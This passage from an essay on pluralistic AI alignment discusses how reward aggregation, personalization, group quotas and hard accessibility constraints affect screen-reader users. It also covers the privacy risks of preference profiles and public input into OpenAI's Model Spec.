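| Maximize the 1st percentile | sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's reward | sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt to stated need, if every screen-reader user states it | table for sighted users, sentences for the others | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Adapt to stated need, if half of them state it | table unless told otherwise | +1 | −6 on average | +0.3 |

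Adapting to a stated need gives the best result if everyone states it, because the two groups can then get different answers. But users who don't state it lose 12 units each. If fewer than a quarter of screen-reader users mentioned the need, writing sentences for everyone would be better on average. A developer therefore still has to choose a good default, and people who don't trust the company, or don't know that it would help to mention a screen reader, depend on that default.

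### A group that supplied no data

None of these methods can learn the needs of a group missing from the data, and no weighting can make up for its absence. The spread of rewards would not include the group's losses, the grouping algorithm would have nobody to put in it, and the lottery could not draw its members. A personalized model could ask a new screen-reader user a few questions, but if the basic reward functions do not measure how an answer sounds when read aloud, no choice of weights will account for it.

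Including a group in the data isn't always enough either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that models can't learn a preference in training when the answers that would satisfy it never appear. The researchers collected sets of four answers from each of 21 models and looked for answers that expressed traditional values or emphasized economic and physical security. On average, only 15 percent of the sets had a traditional answer and 30 percent had one that emphasized security. Models trained on PRISM's answers with four methods, including DPO, had trouble learning either preference.

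The project's prompt for "diverse values" raised those shares to 60 and 53 percent and made all four methods more successful. A similar prompt for diverse layouts could let raters who are blind choose sentences over a table.

A model's knowledge of disability from pretraining can fill some of the gap, but it can be shallow. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) tested 17 models on general questions and found that most gave little detailed guidance even when they mentioned several disabilities. Coverage was particularly poor for speech, developmental and mental health conditions. An assistant that responds well to "I use a screen reader" may therefore do much worse with "I have aphasia".

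### Objections to groups and profiles

A method that protects each group separately can miss people who belong to two groups. Sana and colleagues' quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas for older people and for blind people without including anyone who is both. Adding more groups soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which leaves fewer than four people per combination on average in a dataset the size of Community Alignment.

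Personalized models partly avoid this problem because they don't need a list of groups. A developer can also treat needs as separate instructions. A blind user with memory problems might ask for real headings and no more than five steps, and an assistant could follow both requests even if no rater had asked for both. But needs can conflict, as when a full description of a diagram is too long to remember, and only people with both needs can say which should take priority.

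Another objection is that a model told about a user's disability may resort to stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can flatten the differences between people. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) examines one case, in which models treat disabled users as less capable. It proposes a rule that "accessibility concerns format, not content" and suggests testing it with sensory and motor disabilities. A blind engineer who asks about bridge design may need the answer laid out differently, but blindness is no reason to make it less technical. The paper suggests putting this rule into models' instructions but leaves testing how well that works across models to later research.

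Steering a model by users' needs instead of their identities would reduce the risk of mistaken assumptions. A user who writes "I listen to answers, so put the conclusion first" tells the model what to change, while one who writes "I'm blind" leaves it to guess. Users have less control when a personalized model infers their preferences and represents them as a list of numbers, because they can't read the numbers to find and correct errors. *EXACT* instead describes preferences with explicit attributes and adds the relevant ones to each prompt. A developer could show users these attributes and let them delete any that are wrong.

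Profiles also create a privacy risk, even if nobody asks about disability. If someone always chooses answers that are easy to listen to, an insurer or employer who obtained the summary of their choices might be able to infer that the person uses a screen reader. Sana and colleagues acknowledged the privacy risks of using demographic data and relied on rater codes without names.

A user can reduce the risk by stating a need in one conversation without saving it, but must then repeat it in the next. A saved setting such as "no tables wider than three columns" reveals less than a diagnosis and also suits people with small phones. A setting reveals less about its users when many of them are sighted.

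### Accessibility as a requirement

All of the methods so far treat a usable answer as a preference that a developer may weigh against others. Many disabled people and accessibility specialists would instead treat it as a requirement. A building owner doesn't poll visitors on whether they like the wheelchair ramp, and sighted people's preference for tables seems a poor reason to give a blind person an answer they can't use.

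A developer could put this view into practice by setting a limit instead of a weight:

maximize average reward, provided that screen-reader users can find the answer at least 95 percent of the time

Unlike an average, this requirement protects screen-reader users no matter how few they are. Sighted users' preferences still count, but only in choosing among answers that meet the requirement.

The requirement might also lead the developer to a better answer. An assistant could name the cheapest contract, its price and its catch in the first two sentences, then give a table with properly marked headings. Sighted users would still have their table, and listeners could stop after two sentences or explore the table. The original conflict arose partly because raters chose between only two answers.

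A program can easily check whether headings are marked properly. Usability is harder to check, since it depends on the listener's experience and on the question. Even with a requirement, a developer would need to recruit blind testers to set the 95 percent target and measure performance against it.

A badly chosen requirement could also do harm. A ban on tables would disadvantage blind people who navigate them well, and a fixed rule on length or detail would impose some blind users' preferences on others. It seems sensible to require correct markup and an answer that is easy to find, and to leave other choices to personal settings.

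This approach is also harder to extend beyond disability. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines give developers an agreed minimum for websites, but they don't address whether a reader has the money or time to follow the advice. A developer could require an assistant to mention any large upfront cost. Deciding which needs deserve such protection is a political choice that a reward model can't make.

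### Public input and personal settings in deployed systems

Developers already set some fixed rules in written policies, and OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes initial pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they differed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public feedback as a continuing investment.

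A written policy can protect a small group in a way that pooled comparisons can't. One participant could point out that tables need marked headings, and the company could adopt the rule for everyone without waiting for a majority to prefer it. But that depends on who takes part and whether the questions prompt them to mention tables. General agreement with a policy is also weak evidence about needs it doesn't cover.

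Personal settings, such as saved custom instructions and memory of earlier conversations, are the most common form of steering in current assistants. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model or sort people into groups, but the settings work only as well as the model follows them.
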